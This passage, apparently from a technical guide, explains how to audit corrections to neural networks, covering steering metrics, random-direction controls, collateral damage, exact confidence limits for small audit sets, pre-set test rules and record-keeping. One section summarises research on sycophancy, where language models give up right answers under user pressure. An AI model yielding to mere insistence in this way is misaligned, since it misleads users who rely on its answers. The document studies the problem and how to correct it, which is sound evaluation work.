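Qwen3-8B made this error in 87 of the 548 test cases. The router detected 72 of them. The correction moved 52 away from the tool call, 38 to the right action and 14 to another wrong one. Li and Li calculate two measures from these counts:

$$\text{hit rate}=\frac{38}{52}=0.73,\qquad \text{net target gain}=\frac{38-14}{87}=0.28.$$

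The hit rate excludes errors that the correction leaves unchanged. A correction that changed only one error, to the right action, would have a perfect hit rate but a net target gain of only 1/87, or about 0.01.

Adding a constant to the model's output scores is a much simpler correction, and it did almost as well as changing the activations. It moved 37 errors to the right action and 21 to another wrong one. Over all test cases, it gained 39 right decisions, compared with 40 for the change to the activations. The two corrections also differed in how many errors they moved to another wrong action, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). The test therefore did not show that changing the activations works better.

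How well a classifier detected the error at a layer also poorly predicted how well a correction at that layer worked. In Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier detected one kind of error about equally well at every layer from 16 to 22, but the gain on validation cases from correcting it ranged from 13 to 46 depending on the layer.

### Damage among the decisions that a correction touches

On Phi-3.5-mini, an earlier version of the procedure produced a net gain of 55 right decisions. The router, which looked for three kinds of error, triggered the correction on 200 wrong decisions and 93 right ones. Of the wrong decisions, 107 became right, 46 became wrong in a different way and 47 stayed the same. Of the right decisions, 52 became wrong. The net gain (107 − 52) doesn't show that the correction spoiled more than half of the right decisions it was applied to.

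The same change in behaviour can be good or bad, depending on the request. Suppose a correction makes the model ask the user a question instead of searching for flights. If the user forgot to name a departure city, asking is right. If the user wants something that no available tool can do, the model should decline, so the correction has replaced one error with another. If the request was complete, searching was right and the correction introduced an error.

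Li and Li report collateral damage with two denominators:

$$\frac{\text{broken}}{\text{all right decisions}}=\frac{52}{264}=20\%,\qquad \frac{\text{broken}}{\text{right decisions touched}}=\frac{52}{93}=56\%.$$

The first figure measures the damage that users as a whole will notice, and the second measures the risk each time the correction acts on a decision that was already right. If the router seldom triggers, the first figure stays low even when the correction itself is harmful. The second figure is a better guide to the damage if the requests later change and the router triggers more often.

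Raising the Phi-3.5 router's confidence threshold to 0.9 did not solve the problem, since the correction still broke more than half of the right decisions it was applied to. Across five runs with somewhat different settings, the net gain stayed between 53 and 67, but the number of broken decisions ranged from 16 to 52. A router can still help a great deal. On Qwen3-8B, the correction broke 29 of 176 right decisions when applied to every tool call. With the router, it was applied to only six of them and broke none.

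### Random edits of equal size

On Mistral-7B, the correction increased the number of right decisions by 12, but 20 random directions increased it by an average of 29. A model with a strong bad habit, such as calling tools far too often, may improve after almost any disturbance.

For the main tests, Li and Li used 59 random directions as controls. They added each one at the same layer and in the same amount as the real direction, and only where the router triggered. On Qwen3-8B, the best control had a net target gain of 0.02, compared with 0.28 for the real direction. If the real direction were no better than a random one, it would beat all 59 only one time in 60, so p = 0.017. This is the lowest p possible with 59 controls, so it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

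In a layer with thousands of activations, random directions are nearly perpendicular to the one used for the correction. Testing them can rule out that any change of the same size would work, but not that many similar directions would work equally well. Li and Li therefore also reversed the direction, which changed at most one error, and added it at a later layer, which gave a net target gain of only 0.06.

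Ishimoto and colleagues used the same kind of control for weights, adjusting 472 randomly chosen weights with the same search that RepTran uses. Over 18 sets of errors, this corrected an average of 8.3% of the target errors in the test images, compared with 74.7% when RepTran chose the 472 weights. A third method that chose the same number did about as well as RepTran, even though the two mostly chose different weights. The choice of weights clearly matters, but beating random edits doesn't prove that a repair would work only on the chosen weights.

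### Why two promising results were refused

SAKIKO sets ten conditions. Three require at least 30 errors to correct, a run without technical failures, and unchanged answers when the added amount is zero. A fourth requires the correction to beat the random directions with p at or below 0.05. The remaining six require a hit rate above 0.5, a net target gain above 0, and damage to all right decisions of no more than 5%, each for both the measured value and the unfavourable end of its 95% interval.

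| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 87 | 124 | 96 |
| Moved to the right action | 38 | 37 | 17 |
| Moved to another wrong action | 14 | 27 | 10 |
| Hit rate | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Lower end of its interval | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Net target gain | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Lower end of its interval | 0.12 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Right decisions broken, of those touched | 0 of 6 | 1 of 50 | 1 of 11 |
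| Verdict | Accepted | Refused | Refused |

Qwen3-4B would have passed easily if the test had been the number of right decisions gained, since it gained 39 and Qwen3-8B gained 40. The hit rates for Qwen3-4B and Gemma were above 0.5, but the tests were too small to rule out true rates below 0.5. An 80% chance of showing that a correction's hit rate is above 0.5 requires about 245 moved errors if the true rate is 0.58, and about 30 if it is 0.73. The refusals therefore reflect insufficient evidence and don't show that the corrections failed.

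Under both failed conditions, a change from one wrong action to another also counts as harm. A developer who considers all wrong actions equally bad could reasonably accept the Qwen3-4B correction, which fixed 37 of the target errors and made only one right decision wrong.

The correction accepted for Qwen3-8B broke none of the six decisions it touched, but a sample that small is compatible with a true damage rate of up to 39% among touched decisions. Li and Li acknowledge that this correction would also fail if the 5% limit applied to those decisions.

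### What a small audit set can prove

If the true error rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no errors in $n$ independent examples is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Examples checked without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
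| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For more than about 30 examples, $3/n$ is a good approximation. Adebayo's audit sets held 25 to 150 examples, so a perfect score would be consistent with an error rate as high as 11% for the smallest set and 2% for the largest. The final part of the split suggested earlier for the bone-age network has only ten X-rays of each combination, so even a perfect score on one combination is consistent with an error rate as high as 26%. To show that the rate is below 5%, a reviewer needs 59 examples if there are no errors, 93 if there is one and 124 if there are two.

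The usual formula for error bars fails on small sets. It adds a multiple of $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ to the measured error rate $\hat p$. Both terms are zero when there are no errors, so 25 correct answers out of 25 would give an upper limit of 0%. With two errors in 40, the formula gives an upper limit of 10.7%, whereas the exact limit is 14.9%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such error bars for fewer than a few hundred examples.

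The exact (Clopper–Pearson) method extends the calculation above to any number of errors. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in almost all cases, the method's 95% intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time. The narrower Wilson interval, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends for right-or-wrong data, contained the true value close to 95% of the time, but only 89% in the worst case. For a safety limit, the exact method's more reliable coverage justifies its wider intervals. Some software gives two-sided intervals by default, which would raise the limit for 25 clean examples from 11% to 14%.

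All these limits assume that the examples are a random sample of the cases the network will be used on. Ten X-rays of one child don't count as ten independent examples, and X-rays that a reviewer picked because they looked difficult don't give the error rate for ordinary patients.

To compare a network before and after a correction, engineers should count only the answers that changed between right and wrong. Suppose a correction fixes eight answers and breaks two. If fixing and breaking were equally likely, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would still occur 11% of the time.

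### Setting the rules before the test

Almost any correction looks successful on some measure if there are enough to choose from. Li and Li therefore fixed the main measure, the settings, the random directions and the ten conditions before opening the final test set. They also ruled out using a good secondary result to make up for a failed main one, and wrote down what they could claim from each possible outcome. For instance, if adding a constant to the output scores worked as well as changing the activations, they could not claim that only changing the activations could produce the effect.

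Li and Li used development data to choose which error to correct. They disclose that they set aside one eligible error partly because the two corrections ranked in the opposite order on it. The test therefore supports their claim about the chosen error but can't show which kind of correction is better in general.

The final set must not influence any earlier decision. Li and Li ran each of the three main evaluations on it only once. In *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization* (2025), the researchers similarly moved some test examples into the training data and then measured the improvement on a separate set.

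Human judgement should be blind wherever possible, because a radiologist who knows which answers come from the corrected network may judge them more kindly. Engineers can show the old and new answers unlabelled and in random order, much as Zavattari and colleagues did with 60 shuffled cases. They can also mix in answers from a network with no known fault to estimate how often the reviewer raises false alarms, which were common when Claude Opus 5.5 audited healthy networks. SAKIKO had no such human check. When2Call's labels were generated automatically, and Li and Li did not have people relabel them, so a systematic labelling error could have affected the results unnoticed.

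### When a correction weakens a useful behaviour

Some useful behaviours closely resemble the fault being corrected. Sycophancy, for example, is a language model's tendency to agree with its user. A model should resist mere insistence but still change its mind when the user provides evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured these two behaviours separately in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. After the model answered a question, the user either suggested a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure, or supplied a note that supported the right answer. The researchers counted how often the model gave up a right answer under pressure and how often it corrected a wrong one after seeing the note.

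Researchers trained four models on four datasets to resist pressure. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the model gave in less often. In 9 of those 12, it also became worse at correcting its wrong answers in at least one of two versions of the evidence test, which presented a note either as a reference or as the user's own view. Some of these losses were only about one percentage point, but others were severe. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but its rate of correcting wrong answers fell by 53.7 points with the reference note and 48.9 with the user's view. This would have looked like a success on an audit set containing only pressure cases.

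Adding training examples of the useful behaviour prevented the damage in that case. Giving in still fell by 26.4 points, while self-correction improved by 0.9 and 9.7 points. But in 7 of the 16 combinations, training on both behaviours improved at least one measure and worsened another.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the two behaviours share parts of the network. They used attribution patching to find the 50 neurons that mattered most for each behaviour. Between 38% and 90% were the same, depending on the model and dataset, whereas hardly any would be by chance. However, they measured both behaviours against a conversation with no second message, so neurons that respond to any reply from the user would appear in both lists. A neutral reply would have been a better comparison.

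The overlap also poorly predicted which model would be hardest to correct. Gemma-3-4B had the most shared neurons on all four datasets, yet training on both behaviours achieved both aims on all four. Qwen3-8B had the fewest on three datasets, but the same training succeeded on only one. This may be partly because Qwen3 rarely gave in before training, so it had little room to improve.

Before the correction begins, reviewers should therefore list useful behaviours that resemble the fault and add examples of each to the reference examples. The legitimate questions in Zavattari and colleagues' five-family comparison served this purpose.

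### Repeated rounds

A first correction often fails a check, and engineers try again. Each time they use the same audit set to choose between versions, the chosen version scores a little higher on that set than on other data. Suppose engineers test 20 versions on the same 40 X-rays, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. If the versions make independent errors, the best will score about 91% by luck. Real versions tend to share errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

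The sorting study shows that a training method can produce a good network without being a reliable correction. After about 30 retraining runs, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke had one network that sorted all 19,530 inputs correctly. Because these were all the possible inputs, they knew the network was correct for lists of this size. But the same training method left between 1 and 68 failures in the other four networks, and the average of 15 was worse than the original 11. Nobody can test every possible X-ray, so the best of 30 bone-age networks might have scored well by luck.

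Fresh examples reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. If a useless correction has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five, even when every test uses new examples. Engineers should therefore decide in advance how many attempts they will make, or apply a stricter standard to later ones. They should also set the number of examples in each test in advance, because adding a few at a time and stopping at the first pass also makes a useless correction more likely to pass.

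New examples are necessary in four situations:

- The results on the final set have influenced a decision. Its examples can then join the working part of the audit set.
- The reviewer finds a new kind of error, or a useful behaviour that the set doesn't cover.
- The inputs change, for instance because the hospital buys a different scanner.
- The result is too uncertain to settle the question, as with Qwen3-4B.

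Old examples can still reveal faults that return. When Pahde and colleagues corrected a network's reliance on rulers, its reliance on ink partly returned. Scores on old examples should be reported separately from scores on fresh ones. New training examples should supplement the ordinary ones instead of replacing them. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke suspected that their extra lists had crowded out other inputs, and their only fully correct sorting network came from a mixture that kept a varied set of ordinary lists.

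### What to record

A later reviewer should be able to find out what changed, why someone accepted it and how to undo it. For each correction, the record should contain:

- the original network, with a digital fingerprint of the file so that nobody can confuse it with another version;
- the audit set, including the annotations, who made them and which part each example belonged to;
- the flagged behaviour, the exact change and the old value of everything that changed;
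- the predictions and pass marks, with the date on which the engineers fixed them;
- the original and corrected networks' answers to every example, not only the totals;
- every attempt, including failed and interrupted ones;
- the name of the person who accepted the correction and the harm they considered tolerable.

Li and Li's records show why it matters to keep individual answers. Qwen2.5-7B gained 79 right decisions, but only the totals survive, so nobody can tell how many of its other errors changed into different ones. For Phi-3.5-mini, the individual answers survive, and a later check used them to fix the damage rate among the right decisions that the correction touched. An earlier analysis had divided by all 264 right decisions instead of the 93 touched. However, another run with the same code and settings triggered the correction on 243 decisions instead of 293, and the surviving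 files don't show why.

Corrections can change the same weights, so the record must also list the order in which they were made. Suppose the first correction changes a weight from 0.8 to 0, and a second, for a different fault, later changes it to 0.3. Restoring the weight to 0.8 would undo both. To remove only the first, engineers would have to return to the original network, apply the second correction again and repeat all the checks, because the second may have worked only together with the first.
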